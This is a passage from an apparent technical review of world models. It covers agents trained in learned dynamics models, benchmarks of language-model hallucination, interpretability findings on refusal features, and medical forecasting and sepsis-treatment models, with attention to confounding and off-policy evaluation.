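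### Successes outside the model

Some agents trained on imagined experience have done well in the environment that the model imitates. The best Doom controller survived 1,092 steps on average, compared with 820 for the best earlier entry on the game's public leaderboard, even though its model could not track the number of monsters. MOPO's four-legged robot outperformed every run in its training data. A model can evidently be wrong about many details and still be used to train a useful policy. These results are compatible with the exploitation theorem, which does not prove that training will find the policies that a model misranks.

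These successes came under favourable conditions. Researchers tested the agents in the same game or simulator that had produced the training data, with the same rules. Ha and Schmidhuber describe their tasks as relatively simple, which allowed random play to cover enough of the game, and they expect harder tasks to require repeated rounds of data collection. Failures did no harm, so researchers could try several settings and report the best.

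Two of the five Doom controllers did worse than random play, but that proportion depends on which temperatures Ha and Schmidhuber chose to test. Such experiments measure how far an agent's scores inside the learned model can diverge from its scores in the actual environment. Estimating how often this happens in practice would require records from deployed systems.

### Repairing a model with preferences

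Penalties and halts do not correct the model's errors. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to correct them with a technique also used on language models, in which people compare two answers and developers train the model towards the preferred one. Here the annotator compares two events imagined by the learned model and picks the more realistic one. If the model of a maze lets an agent pass through walls, an annotator who judges success instead may prefer the shortcut and so reinforce the error.

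Let ℓ be the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an event. The method takes the chance that an annotator prefers event A to event B to be

1/(1 + e^(ℓ_B − ℓ_A)).

If the model assigns A twice the probability of B, the predicted chance that the annotator chooses A is two thirds. Training adjusts the model to make the annotator's actual choices as likely as possible. RENEW needs fewer labels because it requests them mostly for situations where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ.

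With 1,600 preference labels, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted moves in a 10 × 10 maze from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the questions were about randomly chosen situations. On Sokoban, 100,000 labels from random questions made the model worse, while the same number from targeted questions reduced its error by about a third. But preferences carry little information, so learning a model from scratch took about a million labels to reach an accuracy comparable to training on 1,000 true transitions.

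The labels came from a program that knew the true outcome, so the experiments did not test human judgement. They measured prediction error and uncertainty, not whether an agent trained in the repaired model did better in the real maze. At 97.2 per cent accuracy, the model still gets about one move in 36 wrong, and an agent could learn to exploit those errors.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues target only obvious violations, such as walking through a wall. In medicine, the dangerous errors may not be obvious. Few people could tell from two forecasts alone whether a potassium level of 4.6 or 6.2 is the more realistic result of a dose.

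### Scoring robot policies in generated video

Developers can also use a learned model to test a policy they trained elsewhere. Tests on real robots require equipment and staff. A video model can instead generate what the robot's camera would record under each policy, and a person or program can count the successes. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to December 2025, lists such testing among the four main uses of video models in robotics.

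They write that video models can avoid the cost of real trials "without compromising the reliability of evaluation results". This is hard to reconcile with the faults they describe. Generated objects appear, disappear or deform in impossible ways, and the models struggle to follow instructions, especially in long videos. If a robot drops a cup and the video then shows it back in the gripper, the evaluation counts a failure as a success.

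Developers can check for such distortions by running several policies in both the learned model and the real environment, then calculating the correlation between imagined and real success rates. But a high correlation can hide the most important error, which is identifying the wrong policy as the best. Suppose five policies succeed in 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of real trials, and in 25, 45, 60, 90 and 80 per cent of imagined ones. The correlation is 0.97, yet the model ranks the two best policies in the wrong order. A developer could use these scores to discard the three weakest policies, but choosing the policy with the highest imagined success rate would mean deploying the second-best one.

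Using a learned model to compare a few finished policies is safer than training a policy inside it, unless one of the policies was trained in that same model. The Doom controller trained at a temperature of 0.10 would have passed a test in its own training model, with 2,086 points out of 2,100.

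## Experiments on when language models make things up

Experiments on language models need a source of true answers, just as the rollout experiments needed a simulator. The simplest source is a list of questions with known answers. A more elaborate one is a small artificial world with a program that records its full state.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, wrote 6,000 factual questions for *AA-Omniscience*. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and a refusal scores zero, so the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

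Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and has a one in five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it refuses to answer the others, it gets 50 right and none wrong, whereas if it guesses, it gets about 60 right and 40 wrong. Guessing raises its accuracy by about ten points but lowers its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) from 50 to about 20.

Real models differ in much the same way. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) with the company's rankings from earlier that year, all on the original questions. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published percentages, so they may be off by one.

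| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 | 42 |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model at the time of the earlier rankings, but per hundred questions it gave only two more right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 more wrong ones. Google's next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, got fewer questions right than Gemini 3.1 Pro but was more reliable, because it gave about a third as many wrong answers.

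Astra and Argon have nearly the same net score, but they would suit different users. About 23 per cent of the answers Astra gives are false, compared with about 13 per cent of Argon's. If the scoring deducted three points for each wrong answer and the models' answers stayed the same, Argon would score about 26 and Astra about 6. Someone who can check every answer may still prefer Astra, because it gives more correct answers.

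In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are not comparable with those above. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 per cent right and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 per cent wrong. It therefore gave a false answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right. This share is the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4 per cent, so it got at most 4 per cent of all the questions wrong. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

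The trade-off also appears between versions of one model. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 refuses factual questions less often than Mythos 5. The newer model gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Newer models fail less often in both ways, though. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28 per cent, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In September 2026, Argon's rate on the same questions was 15 per cent.

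### A signal for familiar names

A model can refuse the right questions only if it has some internal signal of which ones it can answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They approximated the model's internal activity with "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features influence one another.

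The researchers found a group of features that promote a refusal and are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress the refusal. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the refusal and the model answered basketball. For Michael Batkin, an invented name, the refusal features remained active and the model replied that it did not know. The researchers then repeated the question about Batkin while directly activating the features for known names, and the model named a sport for him.

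The signal can be wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising the name suppressed the refusal, even though the model could not recall a suitable paper. If so, the model would be more likely to make things up about a moderately well-known person than about a complete unknown. For example, it might invent a date of birth for a town councillor whose name appears in many news reports that never give one.

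In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features responded to films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could describe, and others to those it could not. Strengthening the first kind made the model invent facts about things it did not know, and strengthening the second made it refuse questions about things it did. Because two research groups found such features in different models, the signal is less likely to be peculiar to one model. But this agreement does not show how many of a model's false answers come from these features misfiring. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

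A dynamics model that predicts potassium has no default refusal to suppress. MOReL's halting rule is a way of adding one from outside.

### One definition for both kinds of model

A language model can also contradict a document it has just received, and researchers have defined hallucination differently for each such task. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common definition. To count hallucinations under this definition, one must first specify a reference world, which consists of the possible states, the interaction history and the rules limiting which states can occur. One must also specify which part of that world is in view and a conflict policy for deciding between sources that disagree. Each factual claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

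The conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence, can change whether a reply counts as a hallucination. Suppose a user supplies a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the passage is the authority, as in summarising, but correct if facts about the real world take precedence.

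Liu, Gangal and colleagues wrote the definition for language models, but it also fits a potassium forecast. The reference world is the patient, and a forecast of 4.6 is false if the level turns out to be 6.2. Hansen and Wang used the word in nearly this sense when they compared rollouts with a simulator. For dynamics models, the definition also needs a tolerance, so that harmless misses do not count as false. The definition treats a statement of probability as a claim only if it is specific enough to be wrong, such as "70 per cent likely". A single patient's outcome can't show whether such a statement was correct.

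### Questions about small worlds

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, applied the definition in three settings where a program can work out the right answer:

- **Grid worlds.** The model reads descriptions of rooms with objects, doors, fire, floods and pressure plates. There are 33 levels and 839 questions.
- **Chess.** The researchers took positions from real puzzles and added 14 random legal moves, so that remembered games were of little help. They asked seven types of question about some 50 positions each.
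- **Computer terminals.** The model reads a log, typically 30,000 to 60,000 characters long, of an AI agent working on a software task. The 529 questions concern files, commands and their results.

Perception questions are about what the current description contains, and memory questions require keeping track of earlier observations. Cause-and-effect questions often require the model to simulate what will happen next, such as which tiles will still be passable after a flood. For many uncertainty questions, the correct answer is that the available information is not enough to tell. Combined questions require using several observations at once. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for two leading models of spring 2026, both allowed to reason at length before answering.

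| Question type | GPT-5.5, grid | GPT-5.5, chess | GPT-5.5, terminal | Opus 4.6, grid | Opus 4.6, chess | Opus 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 9.5 |
| Memory | 5.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| Cause and effect | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 25.2 | 48.0 | 10.4 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | – | 23.1 | 3.4 | – | 39.4 |
| Combined | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 9.4 |

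Liu, Gangal and colleagues conclude that leading models have nearly solved perception but still have difficulty with memory and with simulating forward. That describes the grid worlds well. In the other two settings, GPT-5.5 made almost no errors of either kind, while Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly half of the cause-and-effect questions about chess wrong. (The perception questions in chess are harder than the name suggests, since they ask whether a piece is defended or can capture another.)

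The results also varied within the grid worlds. On a level with a rising flood, Opus 4.6 made no errors, while o3, an older reasoning model from OpenAI, was wrong 43 per cent of the time. A single figure for how well language models simulate forward would therefore mean little. Similarly, Lambert and colleagues found no type of dynamics model that was best on every robot.

Familiarity may explain part of the pattern. The rules of chess appear throughout the training text, while the researchers built the grid levels by hand. That would match Hansen and Wang's finding that world models fail where training data are sparse. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 was presumably trained on as much text about chess as GPT-5.5.

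Some errors came from giving written statements too much weight. On one level, objects drifted down a river, and models repeated the objects' old positions from a notice board instead of calculating the new ones. On another level, the notice board was accurate, but Opus 4.6's error rate was still 42 per cent with it and 28 per cent without it. In chess, adding a second description of the board with two pieces swapped raised GPT-5.5's overall error rate from 0.3 to 4 per cent, although the correct board was still in view.

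Longer reasoning had mixed effects. In the grid worlds, it raised Opus 4.6's error rate on cause-and-effect questions from 20 to 25 per cent. Liu, Gangal and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning creates more opportunities to invent intermediate states. In chess, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 48 per cent of all questions without reasoning and on 0.3 per cent with it. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because models without reasoning had only 256 tokens to answer, which left little room to work through a position.

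GPT-5.5's main weakness in the terminal logs was answering when it should have abstained. It gave a wrong answer to 23 per cent of the uncertainty questions there, compared with 0.1 per cent in the grid worlds. A model that reliably abstains in a tidy test environment may therefore not do so with long, messy material. The terminal rates do not measure everyday error rates, because GPT-5.4 wrote those questions and the researchers kept only the ones it also rated as difficult.

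### Whether errors in text compound

These tests all score single answers, but LeCun's argument concerns what happens after a first error. An early experiment seemed to support it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. The models usually began with yes or no and then gave a reason. After a wrong "no", the reason had to be false as well, for instance that 13 divides 9,677. When asked about such claims separately, GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of its own false claims as false, and ChatGPT identified 67 per cent. The models had apparently made these claims because the claims fitted the answers they had already given.

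That result is now mainly of historical interest, because reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. Later research used longer tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. They counted a step as correct if it followed from the model's own previous total, so an earlier mistake was not counted again. Even by this measure, accuracy fell as the task went on.

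To find out why, the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier steps. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model made new ones, and this happened in larger models too. Errors therefore accumulate faster than LeCun's formula, (1 − e)^n, implies, because the error rate e rises after a mistake. But models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, and they completed much longer tasks.

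Whether a model corrects a mistake also depends on where the mistake appears. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same errors in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, fourteen models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3 per cent. The models could evidently correct the errors but often did not do so unprompted.

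The memory questions in *HalluWorld* are a more recent test of the same ability. The model had to count captures over a long sequence of chess moves without seeing the board. This is close to a rollout, since each move changes the position from which the next one starts. GPT-5.5 made no errors with reasoning and was wrong 85 per cent of the time without it. With only about 48 such questions, the perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of several per cent. Chess also has an advantage over potassium, because a piece is either on a square or not, so a correct step leaves no small error for later steps to amplify.

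How far a false statement spreads depends on whether later text uses it. If a biography gives the wrong date of birth for a town councillor, the next sentence can still name the right party and election, but an age calculated from that date will probably be wrong too. In a dynamics model's rollout, by contrast, a wrong potassium level is always an input to the next step.

A language model that keeps a running total or manages a patient's drug list is in the same position, because its earlier text serves as the state. It can usually return to the original figures because they are still in the text, whereas the potassium model cannot return to the blood test its forecast started from.

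## Studies of medical forecasting models on patient records

A simulator can compute the true outcome of any action, but researchers studying patients have only records of what happened. In a retrospective study, they hide everything in past patients' records after a certain moment, have the model forecast the hidden part, and compare the forecast with the record. If a record shows a potassium of 3.0 in the morning, a dose of potassium chloride, and a potassium of 3.6 in the afternoon, the model receives the first two entries and predicts the third.

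Studying a medical forecasting model on existing patient records is cheap and puts no patient at risk. However, each record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. If the doctor gave the standard dose, nobody can look up what half the dose would have done.

### Delphi-2M and a thousand diseases

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adapts the language model GPT-2 to medical histories. The resulting model, Delphi-2M, takes a list of diagnoses and the age at which each first appeared, plus sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. It returns a rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases and for death. A program can run rollouts by drawing the next diagnosis and its date from these rates.

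Shmatko and colleagues trained the model on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that follows about half a million volunteers. They tested it on another 100,639 participants and then, without adjusting it, on 1.93 million Danes.

The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random person who gets a disease above one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. They compared people of the same sex and similar age, so that predicting more illness in old people would not raise the score. The average AUC across diseases was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Part of the short-term accuracy comes from diagnoses that follow one another within weeks, for instance when a doctor refines an initial diagnosis.

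The average in Denmark was 0.67. The appropriate baseline is the 0.69 that the model reached on UK Biobank's records from July 2020 to July 2022, so the average fell by about 0.02 with the change of country. The Danish data had no information on body mass, smoking or drinking, which may explain some of the drop.

The rollouts were less accurate for individuals than for the whole group. Shmatko and colleagues simulated the future health of about 63,600 participants from the age of 60. In the first year, 17 per cent of the predicted diagnoses were correct, and twenty years later less than 14 per cent were. Predictions from age and sex alone get 12 to 13 per cent right, so by the age of 80 a person's medical history adds very little accuracy. For the whole group, the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. Delphi-2M is therefore more useful for estimating the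 number of strokes in a population than for predicting one person's risk.

For cardiovascular disease and dementia, Delphi-2M was about as accurate as the risk scores that doctors already use. For diabetes it was less accurate than a single blood test, HbA1c. Modest gains are typical of the field. In *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment*, Pollington, Denaxas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 62 studies that used the sequence of events in patients' records. Among those that reported an AUC, using the sequence raised it by a median of 0.042 over simpler models (range −0.023 to 0.33). They also found too little testing on data from other places.

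### Habits of the record-keepers

Delphi-2M also learned patterns that come from how UK Biobank collects its data. Only some participants' histories include hospital records. For diseases that appear only in those records, the model predicts rates about ten times as high for people who already have another hospital entry. Part of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But Shmatko and colleagues conclude that part of it reflects missing records, because the model treats people whose hospital records never reached UK Biobank as healthy.

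Recruitment caused another distortion in the model's estimates of mortality and, indirectly, of deadly diseases such as cancer. Most volunteers joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and the data contain no deaths before recruitment because volunteers had to be alive to join. The volunteers were also richer, better educated and more often white than the British population.

Testing on other UK Biobank participants cannot reveal these errors, because their records have the same gaps. The forecast matches the part of the record withheld for testing, but both differ from what happened to the patient.

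Delphi-2M's inputs do not include treatments, so it predicts what will happen to people under the care they usually get. Shmatko and colleagues caution against reading its predictions as evidence of causes that someone could act on.

### EHRWorld against language models

EHRWorld (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes treatments as input, and its developers compared it directly with language models. They trained it on about 110,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. At each step, the model receives the patient's history and the doctors' new orders. It predicts the result of any test ordered and adds any drug ordered to the history, where the drug can influence later predictions.

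Mu and colleagues tested forecasts for 579 stays in two ways. In next-step forecasts, the model was always given the true history, while full-stay forecasts were rollouts. The overall score averages three measures. The first is the share of numerical results predicted within 25 per cent of the true value. The other two are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive findings that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. One F1 score covers whether a value is normal or abnormal, and the other covers results in words, such as which bacterium a culture grew.

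| Measure | EHRWorld, next step | EHRWorld, full stay | GPT-5.2, next step | GPT-5.2, full stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers within 25% | 0.806 | 0.716 | 0.789 | 0.674 |
| Normal or abnormal | 0.784 | 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.627 |
| Results in words | 0.928 | 0.913 | 0.620 | 0.553 |
| Overall | 0.839 | 0.765 | 0.717 | 0.618 |

EHRWorld scored higher than its rivals throughout, and its score fell less over a full stay. Mu and colleagues measure the decline with a retention rate, the full-stay score divided by the next-step score. They report 92.6 per cent for EHRWorld, but the scores in their table give 91.2 per cent. The 86.2 per cent they report for GPT-5.2 is correct, but their rates for four of the other five rivals are too low. These errors exaggerate EHRWorld's lead, although it still comes first when they are corrected.

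About four fifths of the full-stay gap between the two models comes from results reported in words. For numeric results the gap is 0.04. For classifying results as normal or abnormal, EHRWorld's score fell slightly more over a full stay than GPT-5.2's did (0.117 against 0.114).

EHRWorld and the models it was compared with are all language models. Mu and colleagues made EHRWorld by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct further on hospital records, but they did not train the other models on those records. The most informative comparison is therefore with the same Qwen model before the extra training. Over full stays, the training raised the overall score from 0.456 to 0.765, the share of accurate numbers from 0.659 to 0.716, and the score for results in words from 0.285 to 0.913. The size of that last gain suggests that the model learned, among other things, how this hospital words its results. Nobody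 knows how GPT-5.2 would score after the same training.

All the models also received information that no doctor has at admission. Their input included the diagnoses from the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of the stay. If a patient's kidneys failed on the fourth day, the input could include that diagnosis from the first. During the rollout the models also received the real doctors' orders, and an order for potassium chloride strongly suggests that the patient's potassium is low. The full-stay test hides the results, but these inputs still reveal some of the patient's true state. This does not obviously favour EHRWorld, but it probably makes every model's errors grow more slowly than they would on a ward.

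The 25 per cent tolerance is also generous, since a potassium forecast of 4.7 counts as a success when the true value is a dangerous 6.2. With a 10 per cent tolerance, EHRWorld got 47.5 per cent of the numbers right over full stays and GPT-5.2 got 43.5 per cent. Mu and colleagues write that they did not test whether EHRWorld helps anyone choose a treatment.

### A simulated intensive care unit

Hospital planners use simulations to decide how many beds and nurses they need. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dynamics model for this purpose, also built from MIMIC-IV. The model tracks 64 measurements and 25 types of event, and users can request a forecast for any future time.

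The model did well when it forecast a single outcome from a patient's true history, with an AUC of 0.937 for death in hospital and 0.682 for readmission within 30 days. Li, Wang and colleagues then ran 16 rollouts of 14 days for each of 670 patients, starting from admission to intensive care.

| Within 14 days | Real patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Started breathing support | 29.7% | 44.2% |
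| Started circulatory support | 27.3% | 42.7% |
| Left intensive care alive | 89.9% | 92.1% |
| Died in intensive care | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Average stay | 2.80 days | 2.92 days |

The average stay was almost right, but the model started breathing support about one and a half times as often as the real doctors did and produced nearly a third fewer deaths. Some errors offset one another. For example, the model started too many episodes of breathing support, but those it also ended averaged 20.6 hours instead of 38.7. The model had a high AUC for death but still produced too few deaths, because AUC measures only whether the model ranks patients correctly and the rollouts used the model's own predictions as input.

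These errors may matter little for planning. In one test, the simulated nurses and doctors attended to urgent tasks first instead of in order of arrival. With few staff, this cut the waiting time for urgent tasks by 15.8 hours per patient in the simulated histories and by 15.0 hours when the researchers replayed the real ones. However, the neural network was no better than two much simpler statistical models at predicting how many patients would be on each kind of support. Its average error was 1.58 per cent, compared with 1.53 and 1.24 per cent for the simpler models.

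The network did better because it took into account how patients had reached their present condition. Among patients now on one kind of support, those who had just been on none are less likely to be free of support a day later than those who had just been on two. The actual difference was 6.7 percentage points and the network predicted 6.4, while the simple models could not distinguish the two groups. Li, Wang and colleagues state that their model learns associations under past care, not the effects of treatment.

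Few other medical world models have gone further. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, screened 1,455 records in July 2026 and found 14 studies that met their strict definition, which requires a learned model of how a patient or clinical environment changes. Most of the evidence was retrospective, preclinical or limited to one task. Software did much of the screening, so the review may have missed some studies, but so few studies give little support to claims that such models are ready to guide treatment.

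### Why a good forecast can recommend the wrong treatment

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a severe form of a disease and 100 with a mild form. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones, because they prioritize those who need it most. The drug lowers the risk of death by a fifth in both groups. The table gives the expected number of deaths.

| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
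|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 1.6 of 20 (8%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33.6 of 100 (33.6%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

If the records omit severity, a model can learn only the last row, in which the drug seems to nearly double the risk of death. This distortion, called confounding, occurs because severity influences both who gets the drug and who dies.

The model still forecasts very well. As long as doctors keep their habits, 33.6 per cent of treated patients and 18 per cent of untreated patients will die, as it predicts. It would be perfectly calibrated in a retrospective test, and adding a million more records of the same kind would not change the two death rates.

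The forecast fails when someone uses it to choose treatment. A planner that compares the two options in this model will withhold the drug from all 200 patients, with 36 predicted deaths. The actual number will be 60, because half of the severe patients and a tenth of the mild ones die without the drug. About 52 died under the doctors' previous prescribing habits. This is model exploitation, even though every prediction was correct for the patients in the records.

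If the records do include severity, an analyst can work out the effect by computing the risk within each group and then averaging over all patients:

P(death if everyone gets the drug) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 8% = 24%

P(death if nobody gets it) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

This calculation assumes that severity is the only thing that influences both treatment and death, and that each group contains both treated and untreated patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can confirm the first assumption. For example, a doctor may treat a patient more aggressively because the patient looks grey and confused, which may not be recorded.

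The same problem has complicated research on septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during an infection. Doctors can raise the pressure with fluids or vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Studies of patient records reached different conclusions about whether starting vasopressors early saves lives. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review from 2026, attributes the disagreement mainly to confounding by severity and to differing definitions. Two large randomised trials found no effect on survival when doctors started vasopressors early for all patients.

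In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. In the example above, each arm would contain about 50 severe and 50 mild patients, and the trial would show that 24 per cent of patients die with the drug and 30 per cent without it, even if nobody recorded severity. A dynamics model trained on hospital records has no access to such results unless its developers add them. A language model's training data may include the trial report, but the model may still misquote it.

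### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from records is the AI Clinician, which recommended doses for patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that its treatments had a reliably higher estimated value than those of human doctors, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended.

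The system contained a simple dynamics model. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), the system's developers divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressors gave 25 possible actions. The developers estimated the probability of moving from each state to every other state by counting what had followed each action. A program then searched this model for the policy with the best expected survival.

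Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 models Komorowski and colleagues had built for the original paper, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the real doctors. They then rebuilt the system with records of 5,366 patients. The rebuilt system recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period.

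One suspected cause was that the patient records were summarized in four-hour blocks. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that block may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, which hides the reason for the drug.

Jeter and colleagues reconstructed the system without the original code, used one-hour blocks and chose sicker patients, so the original system might not have made the same recommendation for the untreated patient. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published more details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). But the high score for never treating came from Komorowski, Celi and colleagues' own paper.

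Gottesman and colleagues, who included several of the AI Clinician's developers, had described a similar problem a few months before that system was published. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the data link aggressive treatment with death and contain almost no examples of minimal treatment. From these data, the program estimated that minimal treatment might be better.

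The policies also depended on arbitrary choices. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same records into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on 26 per cent of treatment decisions.

### Scoring a policy on old records

A model's own estimate of how well its policy will do is unreliable. Gottesman and colleagues gave 100 points for survival and −100 for death, with later outcomes counting for less. The doctors scored about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would score about 50 if patients stayed as long as usual. The learned model's estimate for its own policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall by more than half.

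Researchers therefore often use importance sampling, which scores a new policy on real outcomes. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble what the new policy would have done. With π for the new policy, b for the doctors' habits, and s and a for the state and treatment at each step, a patient's weight is

w = [π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂)] × …

If the new policy always recommends one definite dose, a patient's record gets zero weight as soon as the doctor chooses a different one. Suppose doctors choose the recommended dose 80 per cent of the time. Over 13 steps, the average in Gottesman's data, only about 5 per cent of patients match throughout, and each of them counts about 18 times. With less agreement, almost no patients count. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (2024), a study of a sedative,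 the evaluation rested on the equivalent of 3 patients out of 2,531.

Importance sampling also helps explain how a policy of never treating can score well. Doctors almost never leave critically ill patients untreated, so the patients whose records match this policy were mostly never in great danger. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (2022) describes this effect. The deaths of treated patients get a weight near zero, so they barely affect the policy's score. In the drug example, the estimated death rate for withholding the drug would similarly be 18 per cent, when the true rate is 30 per cent.

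Mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the AI Clinician's, but this is weak evidence that its doses are better. Doctors may depart from a typical dose when a patient is unusually ill or is not responding, and such patients die more often whatever the dose.

### Tests with doctors

The AI Clinician's developers later ran it in "shadow mode", in which off-duty doctors reviewed its advice on recent patients, and then planned a bedside study in four British intensive care units, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors treating simulated patients changed their prescriptions in 46 per cent of trials after seeing an AI's suggestion. Some of the suggestions were unsafe, so the effect of such a system depends partly on whether doctors can recognise bad advice.

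*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates the risk of death under twelve combinations of fluids and vasopressors. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored higher overall than the doctors' decisions when evaluated by importance sampling. In some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal values in several organ systems, its recommendations scored slightly lower than the doctors' decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

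The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. Five sepsis experts had already rated the possible treatments. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time. Always following the system's single recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment 31.8 per cent of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation and decided for themselves reached 56.3 per cent, although the improvement over no advice was not statistically significant.

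They often improved a poor recommendation by choosing a slightly different dose. But they also became more likely to adopt the exact recommendation, by about as much when it was poor as when it was good. The experiment used expert opinion as its reference standard, so it did not test whether more patients would have survived.

Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and a second one, vasopressin, may be added later. In *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026), a learned policy called OVISS favoured adding vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. *ABC’S of AI* (2026) urges caution because the estimated survival benefit was larger than earlier trials would suggest. Those trials compared giving such drugs with not giving them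 and found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a plausible range from 0.87 to 1.04.

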